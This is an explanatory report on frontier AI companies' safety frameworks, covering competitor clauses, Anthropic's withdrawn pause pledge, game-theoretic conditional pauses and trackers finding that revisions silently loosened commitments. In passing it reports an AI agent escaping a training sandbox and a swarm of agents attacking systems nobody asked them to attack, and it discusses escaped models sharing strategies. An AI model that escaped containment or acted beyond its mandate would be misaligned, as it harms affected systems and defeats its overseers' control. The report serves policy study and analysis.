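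Real misuse falls somewhere between these two cases. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for the total to stay the same when the models are equally capable: attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two questionable. An attacker may know only the most famous chatbot, or may lack the hardware and skill to run an open-weight model. They think the third is unlikely to hold, because one model may be good at a step where the other is weak.

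The argument for relaxing safeguards mostly fails for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, more people will receive such advice when a second company lowers its standards, whatever the first company does. Two models that each have a 1% chance of escaping human control pose roughly twice the danger of one, and the danger could be greater still because escaped models might exchange code or strategies.

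OpenAI's clause nevertheless covers all three of its tracked categories, including AI self-improvement. Self-improvement is dangerous partly because people could lose control of the AI system, and a rival's recklessness does not make OpenAI's own model easier to control. A clause limited to misuse in cases where attackers could easily switch to a rival's model would fit the argument better.

### How safeguards could ratchet downward

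Even if each decision to relax safeguards looks harmless, several together can lower standards across the industry. Williams and colleagues describe a sudden and a gradual version of this decline.

In the sudden version, one company abandons its safeguards and the others follow to stay competitive, so the least responsible company in effect sets the standard for the rest. With the same invented numbers, but five careful developers at 0.1% each and one careless rival at 1%, the total risk is about 1.5% a year if the dangers are separate accidents. If all five relax to 0.8%, the total rises to about 4.9%, even though each is still safer than the rival and could say it had added only 0.7 percentage points.

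Risk can also rise gradually without any such defector. If a developer dismisses a 0.1 percentage point increase in risk as too small to matter, and makes one such change each quarter, it adds about 0.4 points in a year. Five developers doing the same add about 2 points, though no single decision looks alarming. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of this "risk creep".

OpenAI's requirement to stay stricter than its rival should slow the decline. If every developer followed that rule and judged the others correctly, their safeguards could fall towards those of the most careless company but not below them, and would fall further only if that company's did. This protection fails when developers misjudge each other. Suppose company A underestimates company B's safeguards and relaxes its own until they are weaker than B's, while believing they are still stronger. B then sees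 that A is weaker and relaxes too. Each company can repeat the error in good faith. Since developers know much more about their own safeguards than about anyone else's, they seem more likely to underestimate a rival's safeguards than to overestimate them.

Williams and colleagues argue that nobody should accept comparison with competitors as best practice without much more analysis and public discussion, but they propose no specific limits and leave possible remedies to later work. They also say both kinds of decline are more plausible if no government or other body is monitoring total risk. No developer can monitor it well alone, because the gradual kind of decline depends on what all the others are doing at the same time.

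They mention some reasons for a company to stay strict even when its rivals do not. A reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and strong safeguards prepare a company for future regulation. Amodei says he tells new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition sometimes raises standards, though he accepts that a race to the bottom is also "very real".

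### Has any developer used its clause?

It is unclear whether any developer has used a competitor clause, partly because most could do so without telling anyone. Google DeepMind's and Meta's clauses required no announcement. OpenAI would have to acknowledge an adjustment under its clause, but it would not have to disclose a comparison with rivals made as part of an ordinary release decision.

Public statements by OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that neither has yet used its provision for relaxing safeguards because of a rival. When OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" in September 2026, it said the model needed stronger safeguards and did not claim that a rival's conduct justified weakening them. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 of its policy that the situation it feared, in which it paused alone while careless rivals continued, "has not yet arisen". It was preparing for a problem it expected,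 which suggests it had not used the 2024 footnote.

Anthropic's duty to delay may now apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the company told investors it had met its policy's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, and had said the day before that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably fell short. The duty covers highly capable models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the company may already meet the part of the condition that concerns its own models. Whether the duty applies then depends on whether Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that all competitors close to one are careful.

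Later that month, Amodei announced the pause on general releases and disclosed a delay in training, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Appendix A would require a company in the lead to delay. But Amodei calls Anthropic's actions "voluntary and unilateral", which suggests that the company did not think its policy required them.

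## Does the argument against a unilateral pause hold up?

Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is partly right. A long pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe if its rivals carried on and became more dangerous without it. But Anthropic dropped its pledge before it faced that situation, and a short pause would probably harm it much less than it assumes. A promise to pause if rivals do the same would avoid most of the problem, provided that developers could check on each other and would face consequences for breaking their word.

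The argument has four steps:

- The total risk of a catastrophe depends on what every developer does.
- If Anthropic paused, its rivals would carry on.
- Anthropic would then fall behind and lose its ability to do useful safety research and to influence others.
- A pause by Anthropic alone could therefore make the world less safe.

Williams and Freund think this is a real collective action problem, which no company can solve by acting alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further and said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training models. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes that remark in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a long criticism of the change.

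### How much risk one developer adds

The argument's first step is true, but it doesn't settle whether a pause by one developer would reduce the overall risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of a catastrophe is 2% a year, with 0.2 percentage points coming from the developer that might pause and 1.8 from its rivals. The pause removes the 0.2 points, so it makes the world less safe only if the rivals' share then rises by more than a ninth, to above 2 points. If the developer had accounted for half of the risk, the rivals' share would have to more than double.

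The argument is strongest for a developer that is much safer than its rivals, as Anthropic may be. But Anthropic's old pledge to pause applied only when a model had become dangerous and the safeguards were not ready, which is when Anthropic's own share of the risk would be largest.

The exception that Anthropic added in October 2024 already covered the case where a careless rival crossed a threshold before Anthropic did, but it gave Anthropic no reason to cross one first. Mowshowitz objects that the company is now willing to cross a threshold first, although version 3.0 still requires it to delay if it has a clear lead.

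### Would rivals carry on?

When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy, it explained that it had originally expected other companies to adopt similar policies and governments to turn them into law. Whenever a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic planned to put its own safeguards in place and use the evidence to persuade everyone else to act. It expected governments to be helping by the time the safeguards became too demanding for one company.

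Some of this happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks, and several governments now require them. But Anthropic found that governments acted slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness than safety. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR, which originally proposed such policies, described them as a first step that companies could take themselves. It expected voluntary commitments to be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI".

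An actual pause might have moved rivals and governments more than a policy document did. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted others to deal with the collective action problem. They doubt a report would get the same reaction if it found the risk unacceptable and then justified releasing the model anyway.

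But rivals could easily dismiss a pause as excessive caution if the evidence for it were as ambiguous as Anthropic's evidence on biological weapons risk. Anthropic's models pass most of the tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.

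Nobody had tried a unilateral pause, though. Even as it dropped the pledge, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The closest test came in September 2026, when OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for training. OpenAI says the pause had "a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI has since resumed and is still one of the leading developers. A company can evidently survive a short pause in an emergency, but this is weak evidence about whether it could survive a pause of a year or more.

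That month, rivals also responded to something much weaker than a pause, an essay by Amodei calling for slower development. The four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The endorsements didn't commit the companies to anything, so they are weak evidence that rivals would stop. But they make it harder to assume that nothing Anthropic did would affect its rivals.

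Chinese developers may be harder to influence. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that seventeen leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024, promising to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. A framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, goes further and sets "red lines" that can lead to limits on development, but companies don't have to adopt it. These commitments show some interest in safety, but they give little reason to think that Chinese developers would pause development because an American company had.

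Another objection is that Anthropic helped create the political climate it complains about. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote that things might be different if there were broad support for treating AI like nuclear power, but that asking for too much can do harm. I.M.J. McInnis, in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, said that AI companies are partly responsible for building that support, and that Amodei had instead opened many of his essays by disparaging the idea of a pause. Williams and Freund also thought that Anthropic's own logic called for it to push harder for regulation, which Amodei started to do later in the year.

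### What would a paused developer lose?

Whether the argument holds up depends mostly on how long the pause lasts. A company that stops for two years might lose its staff, its customers and its place among the leading developers, but it would keep them if it stopped for only a month.

Amodei thinks a leading company is best placed to raise its rivals' standards, but he accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A company considering a pause should therefore weigh the influence it would lose against the acceleration it would stop causing.

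It is also unclear how much safety research a pause would prevent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a paused company would have plenty to study. But its findings might apply less and less well to its rivals' newer models, and it would have less money for computing power. Amodei wants developers to slow down together so that they gain the time without losing their commercial position.

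The journalist Garrison Lovely, also quoted by Mowshowitz, makes what may be the most serious objection. He writes that a company that believes the race goes better with it taking part "can never decide not to race". However dangerous AI becomes, the company can always say that the danger would be greater with someone else in front. Amodei allows for stopping in principle, and according to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky says he has written down the circumstances in which he would favour pausing alone. Anthropic's policy has no such list for a company without a clear lead, and publishing one would be a good answer to Lovely.

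Anthropic also has far more money at stake than when it made the pledge. According to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. With that much money, Anthropic can afford a pause more easily than a struggling company could, but its new shareholders may not want one.

### Do firm thresholds make developers less honest?

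In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, gives another argument for the move away from "hard commitments". This argument would apply even if Anthropic had no rivals. As Williams and Freund explain it, crossing one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even to pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one.

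This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose a model's test results are consistent with its being slightly above or slightly below a threshold. If being above it means six months without a new product, the people interpreting the results have a strong reason to conclude that the model is below it. The public then hears that the model is safe when nobody knows whether it is.

But this is a problem whenever a company loses money by reporting bad news, and the usual remedy is to have someone else do the reporting, as when outside auditors check a company's accounts. Anthropic could have kept its thresholds and let outside evaluators decide whether a model had crossed them. The evaluators would face the same ambiguous results, but they would not lose revenue by taking them seriously. Anthropic says no well-established organisations exist to do this, at least when it comes to reviewing its reports.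 Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them.

Anthropic's conduct fits Karnofsky's argument fairly well. It switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 while still unsure whether its model needed them, but Anthropic says those safeguards were a reasonable burden. A pause would have been a much harder test. In November 2026, the company told investors that it had crossed the threshold for automated AI research, which by then carried milder consequences than before. This may show that developers are more candid when candour has milder consequences, and it may also reflect a company's wish to advertise its models' capabilities before selling shares.

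### What is a promise worth if it can be withdrawn?

A promise matters most when it is hard to keep, because a company doesn't need a promise to do what it would have done anyway. In an exchange with Anthropic's staff that Mowshowitz reprints, the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the whole point of a commitment is that people can rely on it when the environment is not favourable. He added that Anthropic had used its commitments to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to binding ones.

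On this view, finding that a pause would be expensive gave Anthropic no reason to drop its pledge, which was meant for exactly that case. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy, and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments.

Many people had been told the commitments were firmer than that. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Drake Thomas, who works there, concedes that many staff, himself included, had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and that this deserves criticism. Thomas also says that from January 2025 staff could see early discussion of a policy like version 3.0. Anthropic published two more versions of the old policy that spring, and still described it as "a public commitment" at the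 start of version 2.2. Outsiders would have wanted to know about the discussion, even if Anthropic had not yet decided on a change.

Few critics think Anthropic should have kept the pledge simply because it had made it. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable". He would like Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but thinks stopping because of the policy would have looked like self-sabotage. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break its word. He still thinks it broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for companies and governments to trust each other. In his view, the policy now contains only statements of intent.

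Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI but giving their own views, reached a more favourable conclusion. Their first reaction was "rather negative", because they thought dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive because they had never thought a pause likely and because they valued the new Risk Reports. They decided that being honest about constraints was better than keeping a commitment Anthropic would not follow. But they wanted more promises that did not depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff working on safety goals, or board approval before releasing very capable models. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse.

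Their preference for honesty is reasonable, but they assume that Anthropic would have broken the pledge. Anthropic could have kept it, with the existing exception for reckless rivals, until a real case arose. It would then have had to explain why that rival justified going ahead, which is harder than explaining why some future rival might.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, also had mixed feelings. He liked the emphasis on public reporting about risk, but he thought the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. His main concern was "frog-boiling", in which danger rises so slowly that no single moment causes alarm. Ten Risk Reports in a row could each truthfully describe a small increase. A fixed threshold, even a somewhat arbitrary one, would force a decision when the risk reached it.

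### The statement against Anthropic

By November, criticism of Anthropic had spread well beyond people who follow safety policies. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised and published the day before the share sale, accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI even as the company warns that such AI could escape human control. It also alleges that Anthropic uses "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbies for regulation that serves its own interests. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

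More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants development to go faster.

The word "quietly" is only partly fair. Anthropic openly announced the end of its pause commitment and gave its reasons, though Zhu found that it had weakened other commitments without mentioning them. The statement accurately describes Anthropic as racing towards a danger it warns about, but doesn't address the company's argument that this is better than leaving the race to others. It could hardly do so, because its signatories include both campaigners for a pause and people who want faster progress. They can agree that Anthropic's reputation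 for safety is undeserved, but not on whether it should stop. The statement is therefore better evidence of how widely people distrust Anthropic than of what the company should do.

### A promise to pause if others do

A developer that fears pausing alone could promise to pause if its rivals do. Whether this changes anything depends on what each developer stands to gain. In the table, developers A and B each choose whether to pause. The numbers are invented and reflect both profit and safety. Higher numbers are better for the developer.

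| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A continues | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Without any promise, both continue. If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. The same is true for B, so each ends up with 1, although each would get 3 if both paused.

Now suppose that A binds itself to pause if B does, and to continue otherwise. B can no longer get ahead by continuing. It can pause and get 3, or continue and get 1, so it pauses. The promise changes B's behaviour without making B any more cautious. A risks nothing by making it, because if B refuses, A continues and gets 1 as before.

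This works only if A is bound by its promise. Once B has paused, A could break the promise and get 4. If B expects that, it will not pause. A penalty worth 2 points would solve the problem, since A would then get 2 by breaking its promise and 3 by keeping it. The penalty could be a fine or a loss of reputation. Because Anthropic withdrew its earlier pledge, others may now believe that it can break a promise with little penalty.

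A must also be able to see what B is doing. If B announces a pause but secretly continues, it gets 4 points if A doesn't notice and 1 if A notices and resumes. With a 50% chance of detection, cheating is worth 2.5 points on average, less than the 3 B gets by pausing honestly. With a 20% chance, cheating is worth 3.4, so B cheats. Imperfect detection can therefore be enough, but if secretly winning the race were worth 10 points instead of 4, A would need to catch B more than about 78% of the time.

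A's conditional promise won't change B's behavior if B would rather race than have both sides pause. B might think the danger is exaggerated, or expect to win. If a joint pause is worth only 0.5 to B, B will keep racing whatever A promises, and A will never have to pause. A company that is confident its rivals prefer to race can make a conditional promise for the publicity.

At the other extreme, both developers may fear a catastrophe so much that even getting ahead is worth only 2. Each would then pause if it expected the other to, so they would need reassurance that the other would pause, but no penalty for breaking an agreement.

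Adding more developers makes the condition harder to meet. If a promise depends on four rivals, and each independently has an 80% chance of joining, the chance that all four join is only 41%. If any three of the four are enough, the chance of meeting the condition rises to 82%, though the one that doesn't join may well be the least careful. Anthropic's remaining duty to delay when it has no clear lead has this problem because a single careless rival can end it.

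### The conditional proposals of 2026

During 2026, the leading companies went from saying they could not slow down alone to proposing ways to slow down together. Early in the year, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators, as Semafor reported. In June, OpenAI called for an international body that could slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

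Amodei set out a fuller plan in September. He said it was time to act because AI was speeding up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states.

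Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, admitting outside evaluators. This was a sensible place to start because evaluators would help developers check on each other, and a company loses little by admitting them before its rivals do. The second step needs government support because, Amodei says, some forms of coordination are "legally challenging". Competition law, for example, restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

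Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the companies could in theory slow down at any time. But the companies were competing for customers and investors, and President Trump opposed a coordinated slowdown.

By December, Amodei was asking for a law. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises an Axios report, he wants a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to help build the next one. He also wants compulsory audits, and suggested the government should be able to block training or releases. Such a law would supply the checks and penalties that a voluntary promise lacks. If every American developer had to wait 90 days, none would fall behind the others, though Chinese developers might gain on them all. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called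 the plan regulatory capture, meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves.

Amodei's condition for a full pause is much harder to meet. According to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, he would support one only if it were global and verifiable and included China, and he warned against delays by the United States alone. A few days earlier he was still calling a pause infeasible and undesirable. The two positions are compatible if he thinks China is unlikely to agree, but then his support for a pause commits Anthropic to very little.

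OpenAI published its own proposal on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to humans. According to Constantin, the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer should have to show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each threshold. Altman and Brockman say shared rules are needed because cautious companies would otherwise fall behind, which is also Anthropic's reason for not pausing alone.

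They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A shared score would make cheating easier to detect if every developer used the same text and let someone else check the result. But perplexity measures general ability, not danger. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in how well they behave and how well their developers have protected them.

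Altman and Brockman write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control. If every leading developer felt that way, a conditional promise might work without penalties. But their proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, so for now a rival can endorse it without giving anything up.

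Some critics doubt that the companies should be designing these limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic wants to help set the pace of a race it is winning. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, sees distrust of the industry as the main obstacle to stronger oversight, and says this distrust extends to safety advocates from within it.

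## How do outside trackers measure the revisions, and what have they found?

Outside trackers either compare each framework with its previous version or grade it as it stands. The comparisons show that developers loosened about three existing commitments for every one they tightened, and that their own accounts of the revisions often didn't make this clear. A framework's grade can rise even after its developer loosens a commitment. In July 2026, a panel of experts gave Anthropic's framework a higher grade than it had received seven months earlier, although the company had since withdrawn its unilateral commitment to pause.

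### From two texts to a silent revision rate

Zhu tried to collect every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks, and any explanations the developers had published for their revisions. Many of the older files came from the Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of web pages. Three early versions of Anthropic's compliance document were missing because the company had withdrawn them. Outsiders can read Anthropic's list of what changed in those versions, but can't check it without the documents.

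Seven developers had published at least two versions of their safety frameworks, giving 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu compared 12 of these pairs in full. For each pair, Zhu listed every commitment in the earlier version and looked for the matching passage in the later one, to see whether the developer had kept, tightened, loosened or removed the commitment, or moved it to another document. Zhu then searched the later version for new commitments. This produced a list of 710 commitments.

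Zhu measured how open the developers were by checking what someone who had read only the developer's own account would know about each material change. A change is "announced" if that reader would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is "partially announced" if the account mentions the right area but not what happened there, as with Microsoft's note about "adjusting" how often it reviews its framework. It is "silent" if nothing in the account points to the change.

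The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. Zhu calculates it in two ways, because a partial announcement could reasonably count as either disclosure or silence:

- strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI, for example, made 42 material changes between its beta framework and version 2. It announced 18 of them, left out 10, and partially announced 14, meaning it indicated where the framework had changed but not how. The strict rate counts the partially announced changes as unannounced, which gives (10 + 14) ÷ 42, or 57%. The lenient rate counts only the changes left out entirely, which gives 10 ÷ 42, or 24%.

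### What changed, and what readers could tell

Across the twelve pairs, developers materially changed 306 existing commitments and loosened 230 of them, or 75%. The eight pairs for which the developer published an account contain 392 material changes, including new commitments, of which 64% counted as silent under the strict reading and 30% under the lenient one. xAI never published an account, so its four revisions have no rate of silent changes.

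| Revision | Loosened, as a share of existing commitments that changed | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 (October 2024) | 82% | 56% | 15% |
| xAI second draft (February 2025) | 100% (one change) | No account | No account |
| OpenAI 2 (April 2025) | 94% | 57% | 24% |
| xAI (August 2025) | 63% | No account | No account |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 (September 2025) | 74% | 75% | 41% |
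| xAI (December 2025) | 25% (four changes) | No account | No account |
| Microsoft (February 2026) | 69% | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic 3.0 (February 2026) | 93% | 67% | 31% |
| Meta 2 (April 2026) | 46% | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 (April 2026) | 38% | 48% | 11% |
| xAI (June 2026) | 71% | No account | No account |
| Naver 2.0 (July 2026) | 73% | 71% | 25% |

The revisions by Google DeepMind and Meta in April 2026 and by xAI in December 2025 went against the trend toward loosening. The share of loosenings stays between 67% (without Anthropic) and 78% whichever developer is left out, so no single company accounts for the overall result.

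Longer accounts were hardly more informative than shorter ones. Anthropic explained version 3.0 in more than 14,000 words but listed only three separate items, and two-thirds of its changes were silent on the strict reading. Google DeepMind explained version 3.1 in 358 words, listed six items, and had the lowest rate of silent changes. Developers that listed more items tended to leave fewer changes silent, although Microsoft also listed six and had the highest rate. Eight accounts are too few to be sure of the pattern.

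The closest thing to a complete account of a revision is a redline, which marks the changes in the text itself. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest. As a test, Zhu traced version 3.1, which had a redline, and found five material changes, all visible in it. If Anthropic had published only its two written summaries, two of the five would have counted as silent on the strict reading. But readers of a redline have to work out for themselves which changes matter and what effect they have. This one marked 15 passages, six of which were editorial, and Anthropic never stated whether two of the material changes tightened or loosened the rules.

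Developers did not mention 78% of their changes to governance, such as who reviews a decision, on the strict reading. That was the highest share for any type of change, and the lowest was 46%, for changes to which dangers a developer tests for. Developers also left out 70% of loosenings, compared with 52% of tightenings. They left out loosenings more often in seven of the eight revisions with an account, all except Anthropic's first.

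### How reliable are the figures?

The 75% leaves out 173 new commitments. Counting them as changes lowers the share of loosenings to about 48%. Neither figure shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because Zhu gives every change the same weight. Anthropic's withdrawal of its commitment to pause and Microsoft's longer interval between reviews each count as one loosening. The new commitments also vary in strength, and a third of them are Meta's.

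The 75% figure is the better measure of whether developers keep their commitments, since a company doesn't keep an old promise by making a new one about something else. But it is a share of only the commitments that changed. The earlier texts in the twelve pairs contained about 536 commitments in total. Developers loosened about 43% of these, tightened 14% and left the other 43% materially unchanged.

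The share also depends a little on Zhu's rule of counting a change as a loosening if it both loosens and tightens. The share is 70% without these mixed cases, and would still be about 58% if they all counted as tightenings.

Seven pairs are missing from the count. Five are Anthropic's redlined revisions, and the other two are Anthropic's version 2.1 and Google DeepMind's version 2.0. Some of these revisions loosened the frameworks in important ways. For example, Anthropic narrowed its rule on insiders, and Google DeepMind made its own safeguards depend on what other developers did. Others tightened the frameworks, such as by giving Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust new powers. The 75% figure therefore covers most of the large revisions but not every change developers have made since 2023.

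Anthropic's Claude classified the changes first. Zhu, the only human to decide on classifications, then checked about a third of the entries one by one and a small sample of the rest. To test the results, Zhu had Claude repeat the work three times and had two other Claude models classify a sample of 50. These two models agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and on its direction, scoring at least 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They scored only about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced a change, which is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

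The figures for silence are therefore less reliable than the figure for loosening. The lenient rate is the least reliable. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-read the entries on which the classifications differed, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Human coders would also help because Anthropic is one of the companies in the study, although there is no sign that Claude favoured it.

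Silence also looks more common when a developer describes its changes in groups, because if it announces one of three changes in a section, Zhu's main measure counts the other two as silent. When Zhu instead counted whole sections, treating a section as announced if any change in it was announced, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Nobody has measured revisions to, say, banks' risk policies in the same way, so it's unclear whether AI developers are unusually quiet about their changes.

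The weakest main finding is that developers are quieter about loosening than about tightening. On the lenient reading the difference nearly disappears, because developers left 33% of loosenings and 30% of tightenings out of their accounts. They were more likely to describe a loosening only vaguely (37% against 22%).

Much of the difference on the strict reading also comes from one company. Google DeepMind fully announced none of the 23 loosenings in its two revisions, but 11 of the 17 tightenings. Without Google DeepMind, the share of changes that weren't fully announced is 65% for loosenings and 59% for tightenings, compared with 70% and 52% when it is included. Some of the other revisions had very few tightenings to compare with, including OpenAI's, which had only two.

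Zhu considers two explanations for the silence, both from the study of organisations. The first is that the people who write a changelog know the themes of a revision but lose track of the details. If so, changelogs should omit tightenings as often as loosenings. The second is that organisations display what makes them look good and say less about the rest. Zhu thinks the second fits better, but stresses that the data can't show intent. Since the gap is small outside Google DeepMind, the first may explain most of the silence at the other companies.

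### A log of edits

Before Zhu's study, the main record of unannounced edits was the AI Policy Watchtower, run by a nonprofit called The Midas Project. The tracker logs changes to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones, and alleged breaches of those policies. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports a consistent pattern of safety commitments giving way when they conflict with releasing a model.

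A log like this can catch individual edits soon after they happen, before a researcher has compared whole documents, and readers can check each entry against the text. It is especially useful when a company replaces a file without changing its version number, as Meta did in 2025.

A log is much less useful for measuring a trend. If it contains 20 loosenings and five tightenings, the company may have loosened four commitments for every one it tightened, or the people keeping the log may have been more likely to notice and record loosenings. Zhu avoids this problem by listing every commitment first and then checking what happened to each one, including those that stayed the same. The Midas Project also criticizes the companies it monitors, arguing that they shouldn't both write the standards and judge whether they have met them. This is a reason to check its entries against the texts before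 drawing conclusions about the industry, though it doesn't make the entries wrong.

### Scores against the standards of other industries

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, rather than comparing versions of each framework. They wrote their study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, for SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, and last updated it in April 2026.

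They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it is willing to accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths. A framework that doesn't mention the subject gets 0%, one that covers it partly gets 25%, and one that covers it in substantial detail gets 75%. Firm promises score higher than statements about what a company "may consider". One researcher gave each initial score, and two others reviewed them all.

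Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, an Emirati company, got 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A framework that combined the best existing answer on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a lot just by copying their rivals.

Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, because version 3.0 came out after the assessment closed. The company's first-place ranking therefore does not cover its current policy.

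xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the assessment, which let Stelling and colleagues see how particular edits affected the scores. xAI's August 2025 revision lost points on:

- outside checks of its safeguards
- outside repetition of its tests
- the use of external auditors
- procedures for escalating problems
- sharing information with outside bodies

Google DeepMind's version 3.0 lost points for how it defined its thresholds and acceptable risk, how it monitored its safeguards after release, and who inside the company could challenge a decision. Several of these losses came from replacing "would" with "may".

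These comparisons support Zhu's finding that both revisions loosened many commitments. But Stelling and colleagues give only the direction of each change in score, not its size, and list only changes that lowered scores. The list omits Google DeepMind's new threshold for harmful manipulation, although they note elsewhere that the company is the only one to cover all four risk areas they looked for. The comparisons therefore show that specific promises became weaker, but not that either framework's total score fell.

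Stelling and colleagues also point out that OpenAI's beta framework promised to keep looking for categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified, but version 2 dropped that promise. Without such a search, a company can't set thresholds for dangers it hasn't thought of. No company now scores above 10% on looking for unidentified risks, and nine of the twelve score zero.

The scores measure only what companies have written, so they will underrate a company with good practices and a vague document and overrate one that ignores its detailed document. Small differences between companies mean little. Meta is one point ahead of Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, a project that looks at a wider range of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons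 for every score, so readers can check whether G42 was scored generously.

### Letter grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies in six areas, one of which is safety frameworks. The others include current harms, governance and preparation for existential risks. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades.

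The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out in December and used nearly the same method, with eight experts, eight companies and 35 indicators. Readers can therefore compare the grades for frameworks with Zhu's counts for the revisions that came between the two sets of evidence.

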